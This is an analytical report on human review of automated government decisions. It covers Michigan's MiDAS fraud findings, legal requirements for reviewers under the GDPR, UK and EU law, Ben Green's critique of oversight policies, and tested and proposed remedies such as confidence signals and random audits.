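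### Michigan's two error rates

MiDAS allows a rare comparison between fraud findings that a computer made alone and those in which staff had some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used the system to identify fraud and set penalties from October 2013 to August 2015, and later reviewed the findings, starting with the fully automated ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported the error rate for these, and the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for the others.

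| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong or overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Another Associated Press (2017) story, published on the day of the agency's announcement, put the second rate at about 44 per cent. The agency's counts give a rate of 47.5 per cent (6,872 overturned out of 14,454).

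By then, the agency had reviewed only half of its roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement. If it upheld all the others, the rate would fall to about 25 per cent, and if it overturned them all, the rate would rise to about 73 per cent. Even the higher figure is well below 93 per cent, so the unfinished review can't explain the gap.

The gap still doesn't show that staff halved the number of errors, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. For example, the computer might have dealt alone with people who had never replied, while staff handled those who had sent in some information. The automated findings might then have been worse because the agency had less evidence. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to one routine step.

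Another difficulty is that the review covered only cases in which the agency had found fraud. If a member of staff looked at a flag and cleared the claimant, there was no fraud finding to overturn. Two invented groups of 1,000 flags show how much this could matter, assuming that staff never clear someone who did commit fraud:

| | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags that staff clear | Fraud findings left | Share of findings that are wrong |
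|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags as poor as the automated findings | 930 | 70 | 867 | 133 | 47.4% |
| Much better flags | 475 | 525 | 0 | 1,000 | 47.5% |

In the first row, staff stop 93 per cent of the false accusations, while in the second they approve every one. An agency that looked only at the final error rate could not tell these two offices apart. To find out what Michigan's staff contributed, it would need to know how many flags they cleared and how many of the people cleared were innocent.

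The comparison does support the more limited conclusion that staff involvement was not a reliable safeguard, since staff took part in thousands of findings that the agency later could not defend.

### What Michigan's staff could have caught

The agency also published its reasons for overturning the findings that staff had helped make. We calculated the case numbers in the next table from the percentages, and the last column is our judgement of what a careful caseworker could have done at the time.

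| Reason for the reversal | Share | Cases | Could the caseworker have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,948 | Only by getting weekly figures or rejecting the agency's method |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,031 | Often, with enough time to make contact |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Only by waiting longer or reopening the case |
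| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 344 | Probably, by checking the payment record |
| The appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 | Unclear |

Averaging caused roughly the same errors in Michigan as in Australia. Suppose a worker earns US$6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining weeks. Averaged over the whole quarter, her wages come to US$500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging. Michigan's agency overturned 47.5 per cent of the findings it reviewed; without the reversals due to averaging, the figure would have been about 13 per cent.

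Some of these claimants may not have been innocent. The agency reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it said that employers often failed to do so. The original decision and the review could therefore reach opposite results from the same incomplete evidence, because the agency had first used an average when weekly figures were missing and later treated their absence as a reason to reverse the finding. Part of the 47.5 per cent reflects this rule change, which a caseworker could not have made alone.

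A caseworker might have avoided the error by phoning those claimants the agency could reach, but finding time to call was probably difficult. In a September 2014 report quoted by Government Technology, the consultancy CSG found that older cases made up 33 per cent of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because staff had to work with data converted from another system. CSG expected the backlog to continue.

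The 344 cases without an overpayment are the most likely to be individual errors, because a fraud finding required an overpayment and staff could presumably have checked for one. Even if all of them were caseworkers' mistakes, they make up only one in 20 reversals. Training and more time might have prevented many of these errors, as well as some of the errors that a phone call could have resolved. To prevent the 4,948 findings based on averaged wages, the agency would have had to stop treating an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular week.

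## What does the law require of the reviewer, and can the requirement work?

The main laws on automated decisions either require a person to take part or give people extra rights when nobody does. Several also require that person to have training and the authority to disagree with the tool. None sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload.

A hypothetical benefits official decides 60 files a day and has seven minutes for each. A tool recommends paying or refusing each claim, and she approves its recommendation in 59 files out of 60. She has taken a short course on the software and can legally override it, but checking a file fully would take 20 minutes.

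Her approval rate alone doesn't show whether she is doing her job, since the tool may be right that often. The seven minutes are better evidence, because she can't be checking most of the files fully in that time.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept a version of it after Brexit. Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced that version's rules on automated decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools used to assess eligibility for public benefits and many used in policing and asylum. Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21.

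| Rule | Competence and training | Authority | Time or workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in regulators' guidelines | Only in regulators' guidelines | Not mentioned |
| UK 2025 Act | Only in the regulator's draft guidance | Only in the regulator's draft guidance | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority, and a system that lets people override it | Only "necessary support" |
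| Canada's Directive, April 2023 text | None at the lowest impact level, recurring courses at the highest | A human makes the final decision at the two highest levels | Not mentioned |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Enough to interpret and act on the output | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | Not mentioned |

### When does her decision count as automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and, most importantly for public bodies, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The article doesn't define what kind of human reviewer would take a decision outside its scope, but European data protection authorities have issued guidelines on this. The review must be more than a "token gesture",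 and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result does not meet that standard.

The benefits official has the authority to change the software's results, and she changes one in 60. A claimant could still argue that in his case she only confirmed the software's recommendation. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance of July 2025 would help him. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs. The official hasn't considered those factors if they are in documents she has no time to open.

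In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this kind of review harder to defend in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score.

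By that reasoning, Article 22 would cover the tool's output even though the official signed the decision, if she relied on it as heavily as the lenders did. But the court did not say what percentage of approvals counts as strong reliance, and a judge who inferred strong reliance from approvals alone would treat a careful official with an excellent tool like a careless one. The case also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it is less certain how the judgment applies to scores that an agency calculates for its own staff.

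Under the UK Act, a significant decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act gives little further guidance on what counts as meaningful, but the government can specify what does or doesn't count, with Parliament's approval.

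The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, is more specific in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). The ICO says the reviewer needs training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. She should consider the relevant data and have the discretion to alter the decision. She should review the decision about each person before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. The ICO is consulting on this draft and will use the guidance to inform a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

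A hiring example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is similar to the seven-minute case. A manager had been trained to review every candidate's score, but only glanced at candidates the software had marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treated those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had the training and could see every candidate's answers.

If the benefits official fully checks 21 files and glances at the other 39, 21 claimants have had a human decision and 39 an automated one under the ICO's approach. She signed all 60, so the agency couldn't tell which were which unless it recorded what she did, as the ICO recommends. If she instead spends seven minutes on every file, whether a decision counts as human depends on what is in the file. Seven minutes may be plenty for a claim with two payslips but far too little for one with a disputed medical history.

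If the 39 decisions were found to be automated, that alone would not make them unlawful. The agency would have to tell the claimants about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and arrange human intervention if they asked for it. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Section 80 does not prevent the human intervention from being a seven-minute review by a colleague.

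The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated even if the official who could reject it never opened the file. This suggests that Parliament meant "meaningful" to require more than an unused power to object. Organisations have not applied the "meaningful" standard consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

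These laws also give agencies an awkward incentive, because the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once a person's involvement counts as meaningful. *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023) argued, before the SCHUFA judgment, that the law covered only fully automated decisions and neglected officials who follow a tool's suggestions. It described the danger as greatest where people routinely make many similar decisions. The court and the ICO have narrowed this gap by treating some of those officials' decisions as automated, but neither has required anyone to give the officials more time.

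### Rules about the reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes these requirements as going further than the GDPR.

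Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed both from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems like the official's. If a public authority's tool is already in use by then and its design doesn't change significantly, the authority and the supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

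The same amendment weakened Article 4, the duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The official's short course may well be enough to meet this duty.

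Once Articles 14 and 26 apply, the supplier of the reviewer's tool could probably meet the design duty with clear output, a warning about automation bias and a working override button. Her agency would find its duty harder to meet if a court decided that "necessary support" includes time. That is a natural reading, because the authority to override is of little use to someone who has no time to look at the evidence, but no court can test it until the duty applies. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles and could answer the question there.

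The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides systems into four levels by their likely impact. Under the April 2023 text of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The official would satisfy this rule, the most important one, simply by signing. Staff must complete courses at the third level, and at the fourth the courses must recur and the department must be able to verify completion. The training has to be adequate for staff to "review, explain and oversee" the system, so a brief course on how to operate the software could fall short. The government has since reviewed the Directive and planned to publish the result in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

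The Directive covers rules-based software as well as machine learning, but the AI Act largely excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A formula like Robodebt's income averaging would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

Memorandum M-25-21 would require an American federal agency to train the official to interpret the tool's output and to provide oversight suited to the use. Her seven minutes would not break any stated limit. The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, which run many of the American tools that researchers have studied, including the child protection scores in Allegheny and Douglas counties.

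Official advice in Europe addresses working conditions more directly. In *Human Oversight* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends that reviewers have enough time and fair working conditions. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) adds that high-risk uses need more formal and robust oversight than low-risk ones.

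The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves decisions. This test is harder to meet than the legal ones because it concerns results. However much training and authority the official has, she meets it only if her few overrides correct more harm than they cause. Her agency can find out only by checking a sample of her decisions against the right answers.

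### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that making human oversight the main safeguard is a mistake. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others emphasise the official's discretion or demand meaningful human input. His argument can be set out in five steps:

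1. Governments know that algorithms make mistakes and can discriminate, and they rely on human oversight to prevent the harm.
2. Oversight can do this only if people can tell when to reject the algorithm's advice.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, and attempts to help them with training or better design have had limited success.
4. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the tool's faults in place while making the tool look safe enough to adopt.
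5. When something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

Green argues for what he calls institutional oversight, in which agencies would have to justify a tool before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that evidence supports any human oversight they propose. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and decide whether to approve the tool.

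The third step needs qualification. Los Angeles caseworkers could hardly tell good chatbots from bad ones, but Allegheny's hotline staff sent investigators to many families whose risk a faulty score had understated. Swedish caseworkers' overrides worked best when they were based on a fact the algorithm didn't have. People are generally unreliable overseers but can be useful in particular jobs. A safeguard that stops some errors is worth having if it creates fewer than it stops.

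Poor oversight may reflect poor working conditions. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, describes a case in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, limited training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using that authority effectively. The Polish clerks who knowingly accepted wrong profiles fit this description too, so it would be unfair to conclude from their behaviour that people can't oversee software.

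Green is aware of the problem. Hindi (2025) reports in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer* that he told the Financial Times human overseers are often "on a tight schedule". His argument doesn't depend on whether reviewers fail because of human psychology or the demands of their working day, as long as they fail under the conditions agencies actually give them.

The remedy depends on whether reviewers are limited by psychology or by a lack of time and knowledge. Agencies could pay for more time and knowledge, but extra staff would be a waste of money if the limits are psychological. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong, while engineering students who practised on missed alarms became much better at noticing them. None of the training experiments compared public servants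 who had ample time, access to the evidence and practice on their own tool's errors with colleagues who lacked all three, so it is plausible but unproven that these conditions would make review effective.

Good conditions also cost money. Checking the official's 60 files at 20 minutes each would take 1,200 minutes, or nearly three working days of 420 minutes. An agency that bought the tool to save staff would need almost three people where it now has one. It might reasonably choose to check fewer files more carefully, but then it could no longer tell the public that an official properly examines every case.

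The main laws leave the reviewer's workload to the agency, so the poor-conditions reply supports part of Green's case. Anyone who believes that reviewers can work well with enough time and training has good reason to want proof that a particular agency provides both, and Green would require that proof, among other things. The reply counts only against the stronger view that human oversight is bound to fail.

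### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Green's fourth step is about how agencies behave, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The Department for Work and Pensions has cited "meaningful human input" to Parliament as a safeguard for its tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they had the discretion to disagree with it. The promise of human judgement did not show in either case that the tools were accurate or that people would notice their errors.

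But examples like these can't show that an oversight requirement leads agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise reject. Australia's government removed most of the human checking when it introduced Robodebt. An agency that wants a cheap tool may adopt it whether or not the law requires a reviewer. If so, the requirement at least gives someone a chance to object. To test Green's claim, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without such a rule.

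Some rules also stop agencies from using a reviewer to avoid other requirements. The European Commission states in draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), that a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, though the type of involvement can help show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Under M-25-21, a use can likewise count as "high-impact" whether or not a human oversees the decision. The AI Act requires risk management and accuracy as well as oversight, so a reviewer would not make up for an inaccurate tool. Green's criticism applies more strongly to laws that drop the other safeguards when a person is involved.

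The claim about blame is also only partly right. The EDPS takes it seriously and warns organisations against using human oversight as a fallback when a system fails. But following a tool can also protect officials, as it seems to have done for Kentucky judges who accepted recommendations for leniency. The official could then excuse a mistake by having relied on the software, and the agency by having relied on the official, which would leave the claimant with no one to hold responsible.

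Critics can also object that catching errors is only one purpose of human involvement. A claimant may want someone to hear their explanation, use discretion or give reasons that make sense, and a study of error rates measures none of this. This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about benefits or children even where the software is more accurate. But it does not justify an arrangement in which an official spends seven minutes reading a recommendation and never speaks to the claimant.

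### Would proof in advance work better?

Under Green's proposal, the official's agency would have to show that officials with seven minutes per file improve the tool's decisions. It could not rely on her job title, her training or her power to override the tool. If officials didn't improve the decisions, the agency could give them more time, improve the tool or decide not to use it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 rules required departments to publish an impact assessment before using a system. Systems at the second impact level and above also needed an expert review, and those at the highest level needed approval from the Treasury Board. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. Neither set of rules requires agencies to show that reviewers catch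 errors.

Advance approval also has weaknesses. Green's version relies on agencies to supply much of the evidence, and an agency that wants a tool has a reason to present it favourably. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and an official later misled the Ombudsman. A public vote might approve a harsh tool because the people it affects are unpopular. Delaying a good tool does harm, as it would have with the algorithm that reduced child injuries in one trial.

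Approval also comes before officials review most of the cases. An agency could show that officials catch enough errors at 20 minutes per file, win approval, and then a year later cut the time to seven minutes when a backlog builds up. Green's test would protect claimants from this only if the approval covered working conditions as well as the software, and lapsed when either changed.

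## Which oversight arrangements reduce these failures?

To help officials catch more of a tool's errors, an agency can change what they see and do in each case, or change how it distributes and checks the work. Researchers have tested many on-screen remedies, though mostly on online workers and doctors. Support for changing an agency's procedures often comes from reasoning or from evidence about a related problem, and the tables mark those remedies as "proposed".

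### Remedies within a single decision

| Remedy | How it should help | Status | Staff time | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | The official has her own view to compare | Tested elsewhere, mixed results | A second decision in every case | She defends her first answer against good advice |
| Prompts that force a check | They interrupt automatic acceptance | Tested elsewhere, mixed results | Seconds or minutes per case | Frustration |
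| Confidence signals | They direct effort to doubtful advice | Tested elsewhere, mixed results | Almost none | Less checking of confident errors |
| Withholding some advice | The official has fewer recommendations to weigh | Tested elsewhere | A full decision wherever advice is missing | Less confident staff may reject more good advice |
| Evidence on the same screen | Checking takes less effort | Tested elsewhere | Reading time | Attention only to documents the tool picked |
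| Explanations | The official can judge the grounds for the advice | Tested on public servants, no clear benefit | Reading time | Staff read the explanation instead of the evidence |

A cognitive forcing function is a prompt that interrupts automatic acceptance of advice. The software might hold back its advice until the person has given an answer, or ask why the advice could be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective prompts were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

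Later results are less consistent. Raees and Papangelis list forcing prompts among the few remedies that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. That task is closer to a caseworker's risk assessment than most experimental tasks are. The prompts may have failed because making people stop and think doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

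Prompts may also work less well with office staff than with online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker signs of automation bias when specialists did realistic tasks. If prompts help mainly by making careless participants pay attention, they will help less with professionals who are already attentive.

Child protection teams in Douglas County judged each report before they saw the score, but nobody compared this with showing the score first, so their experience doesn't show whether judging first reduces these failures among public servants.

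### A traffic light for each recommendation

An official can read a confidence signal in almost no time, but in the review by Raees and Papangelis, displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect on whether people relied on it appropriately. A more elaborate signal had a better result in a medical trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

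The 72 doctors had all had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw two cues:

1. a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark test
2. an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average from three other language models of different makes.

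Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain of this size would matter, because flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points in the same team's earlier trial.

The 7.6-point result combines cases with wrong advice and cases with correct advice, but an agency needs to know the effect on each. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than an agency should accept from a tool in use. The next table shows three hypothetical ways to split the result, assuming all six cases count equally.

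| Effect where advice was wrong | Effect where advice was correct | Average in the trial | Average if one recommendation in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the bottom row, the cues make doctors doubt good advice as well as bad. On balance, this helps when half the advice is wrong but hurts when only a tenth is. Any of the rows could have produced the overall figure.

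The researchers had also planted the errors, and three other models could presumably spot many of them. When language models make mistakes on their own, for instance about a benefit rule that changed last month, they may all make the same one. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and the official would have less reason to check it. An agency should compare the colours with the right answers on its own past files before showing them to anyone.

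### Withholding advice

A tool can also withhold a recommendation when it is likely to be wrong, as McLaughlin and Spiess proposed for judges. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI system that advised on all of them or only some. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it was selective, while others tended to accept less.

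The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort. People with firm views have to reconcile them with every recommendation, so they welcome a break from the advice, while less confident people then have to decide without help. When the system gave advice every time, the self-rated experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on, although it was sound throughout.

Because all the advice was sound, the experiment can't show whether people accept more errors from a tool that advises only on some cases. They might if they treat the presence of advice as a sign that it is right. The system also withheld advice at random, whereas an agency would withhold it in the hardest cases, which would take officials the longest to decide unaided.

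### Evidence and explanations

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the screen. Whether the verdict was right or wrong, they named the documents as the most useful source of information. They used the documents less when the system also explained its verdict in words, but went back to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed.

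People are probably more likely to check sources when checking is convenient. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened any of the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time when the sources were links to other websites. In a tool that summarises case files, caseworkers would probably use a citation that opens the right page beside the summary more than they would use a page number. But such a citation leads only to pages the software has already found. A list of the pages that the summary never cites would show caseworkers where to look for omissions.

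People may trust an automated tool even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI system's classifications of patients along with treatment results that contradicted them, and the doctors still trusted the classifications. In one of the two experiments, the doctors did not notice that the treatment had no effect on any patient.

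Explanations have done little to help people catch errors. They did not significantly change Dutch police officers' trust in advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An official can check an explanation such as "the payslip on page 4 gives a weekly wage, but the form treats it as monthly" by turning to page 4. But if the tool lists the twenty factors that raised a family's risk score, she would have to assess the family herself to know whether the score was right.

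### Remedies for the agency

| Remedy | How it should help | Status | Staff time | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload limits or protected review time | Officials have time to check | Proposed | High | Longer waits, or less time for other files |
| Distributing cases by algorithm | It evens out workloads | Tested on public servants, for speed only | Saves managers' time | Hard cases go to the wrong people |
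| Sending only uncertain cases to people | Scarce time goes to likely errors | Proposed | Low | Nobody sees the confident errors |
| Second reviewers | Another person can catch the mistake | Proposed for tools, in use for food stamps | About 5 to 7.5 minutes per case in one state | Each person relies on the other |
| Cut-offs that follow capacity | Overrides no longer conceal rationing | Proposed | Little | The same score has different results in different weeks |
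| Random audits of accepted advice | They measure errors nobody reported | Proposed for tools, in use for food stamps | About ten working days for 200 full checks | Staff concentrate on what the audit counts |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Overriding is no longer the only choice that needs an explanation | Proposed | About an hour a day at 60 files | Stock phrases |
| Planted test cases with feedback | Officials practise on known errors | Tested elsewhere, as training | A few files a month | Staff look for tests, not errors |
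| Trials of official and tool together | They show whether oversight works before launch | Tested on public servants | Staff time during the trial | Results go out of date |

Giving officials more time to check files works only if the agency also reduces their targets. An official with 60 files in a 420-minute day has seven minutes for each, but a full check takes twenty. If her manager reserves two hours for full checks, she can check six files properly. Unless her target is reduced, the other 54 files then get about five and a half minutes each instead of seven.

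A limit on the number of files also counts every file as the same amount of work. An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows why this matters. The agency brings cases against companies that break environmental rules, and its legal analysts have to finish each case before a deadline. Managers had always assigned the cases, but in 2023 the agency built an algorithm to assign them instead, partly to even out workloads.

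Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested automated case assignment on 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. An algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. They then randomly chose some analysts to keep their lists and erased the other analysts' lists so that managers could redistribute those cases. Separately, they showed a suggested completion date on randomly selected cases.

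By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44 per cent of the cases distributed by managers and 38 per cent of those distributed by the algorithm. Adjusting for differences among cases and among analysts reduced the gap to about 5 percentage points. Suggested dates raised the completion rate by about 4 points, mainly for cases distributed by managers. Both effects are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so either could plausibly be due to chance.

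The gap probably arose because managers knew their staff. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to give a complex case to an experienced analyst than to an inexperienced one, while the algorithm made almost no such distinction. Its lists did worst on complex cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear difference in fines or appeal results. They also note that managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have improved their choices.

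The experiment measured speed, and the algorithm gave no advice on how to decide a case, so the results are not direct evidence about over-reliance. They do suggest that an agency should not assign review work by the number of files. An experienced official may be the only person in the office who would recognise a wrong recommendation in a complicated case.

### Choosing which cases people check

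An agency that has time to check only some cases fully does better to check those where the tool is likely to be wrong, if it can identify them. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff can check 300. If they pick cases at random, they will see about 30 of the errors. If they check the 300 in which the tool was least confident, and those contain 70 errors, they will see more than twice as many for the same effort.

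The other 30 errors are in cases the tool was confident about, which nobody will review. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 300 least confident cases will also contain only about 30 errors, and the agency will have gained nothing. The agency can find out by continuing to check a random sample of the confident cases. In Britain, the regulator's approach would also treat significant decisions that no one had reviewed as automated, which would give the people affected the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

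American food stamp agencies also have to decide how much a second reviewer should check. From October 2027, a 2025 law will make states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more pay part of the cost of benefits. Many states are therefore having an experienced colleague check cases before payment. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* warns that reviewing every case isn't feasible, and advises agencies to concentrate on the parts of a case that most often go wrong.

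In one state, experienced staff took less than 5 minutes per case to check income alone and about 7.5 minutes to check more than income (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). The state projected from past data that such reviews of selected cases would cut its error rate by about a quarter.

Chohlas-Wood used federal records of past errors to simulate two ways of directing reviewers. In one, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and reviewers searched them for errors. In the other, a language model read each file and flagged specific discrepancies. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

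This result depends heavily on assumptions about the flags. The simulation assumed that a reviewer needs 5 minutes per flag, that 80 per cent of flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of those. An extra calculation from these numbers gives

5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) = 7.8 minutes per corrected error

In the simulation, reviewers without a flag had 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earnings, and a 50 per cent chance of correcting any errors there. Each successful check would therefore take an average of 20 minutes of reviewing even if every part they opened contained an error, and 100 minutes if one in five did. Chohlas-Wood found that flags kept their advantage under a wide range of assumptions, but noted that language models' ability to find these errors is largely unproven.

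Flags would also miss income that an applicant never mentioned, because the file holds no trace of it. In the combined method, reviewers check only the flags in a flagged case, so they may miss errors elsewhere in the file.

A second reviewer catches the most errors when she works independently. If two people each miss 40 per cent of a tool's errors, for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer sees the tool's recommendation and her colleague's approval and defers to both, the pair will miss nearly 40 per cent and cost twice as much as one reviewer. She should therefore decide from the documents before seeing either, at least in some cases.

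Agencies can also adjust the tool's cut-off score to match how many cases they can investigate, so that overrides better reflect what staff think of each case. Hotline staff sent fewer calls for investigation when their agency had more open cases, so their overrides reflected the shortage of investigators as well as their judgements about families. Suppose a hotline takes 100 calls a week and investigators can visit 40 families. The agency could set the cut-off so that the tool recommends about 35 visits, leaving five for families whose scores staff think are too low. If capacity fell to 25 the next week, the agency would raise the cut-off.

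The drawback is that a family with a score of 15 gets a visit one week and not the next. This already happens when screeners ration visits themselves, but a published cut-off would make it visible and give the agency evidence to support requests for more investigators. Some allegations should lead to a visit regardless of that week's cut-off.

### Auditing what officials accept

A random audit can estimate how many wrong recommendations officials accept. Suppose officials accepted 5,000 recommendations last month and 100 of them (2 per cent) were wrong. A manager picks 200 of the accepted cases at random, and experienced staff decide each one again from the original documents. The sample should contain about four errors.

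The sample won't always contain exactly four errors, but more than 95 out of 100 such samples would contain between one and eight. The manager sees only the sample, so she has to use the errors found in it to estimate how many probably exist overall.

| Errors in the sample of 200 | Best estimate for all 5,000 | Plausible range (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 to 250 |
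| 12 | 300 | 160 to 510 |

If she finds four errors, she can be fairly confident that no more than about 5 per cent of accepted recommendations are wrong, but she can't say whether the figure is 1 per cent or 4 per cent. If she finds none, there could still be dozens of errors, so she has no grounds for telling the public that the tool is error-free.

The sample is too small to rank her staff. Twenty officials would have about ten audited cases each, and one error in ten could easily be bad luck. The sample isn't much better for comparing offices. If two offices have error rates of 2 and 4 per cent and each audits 200 cases, there is roughly a one in seven chance that the worse office will show no more errors than the better one. She would need more than 1,000 cases from each office to detect such a difference reliably.

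The four files may be more useful than the estimate. If three of them went wrong because the software misread the same form, the manager can search all 5,000 cases for that form. At 20 minutes each, the 200 checks take nearly ten working days, compared with about 238 to check every case.

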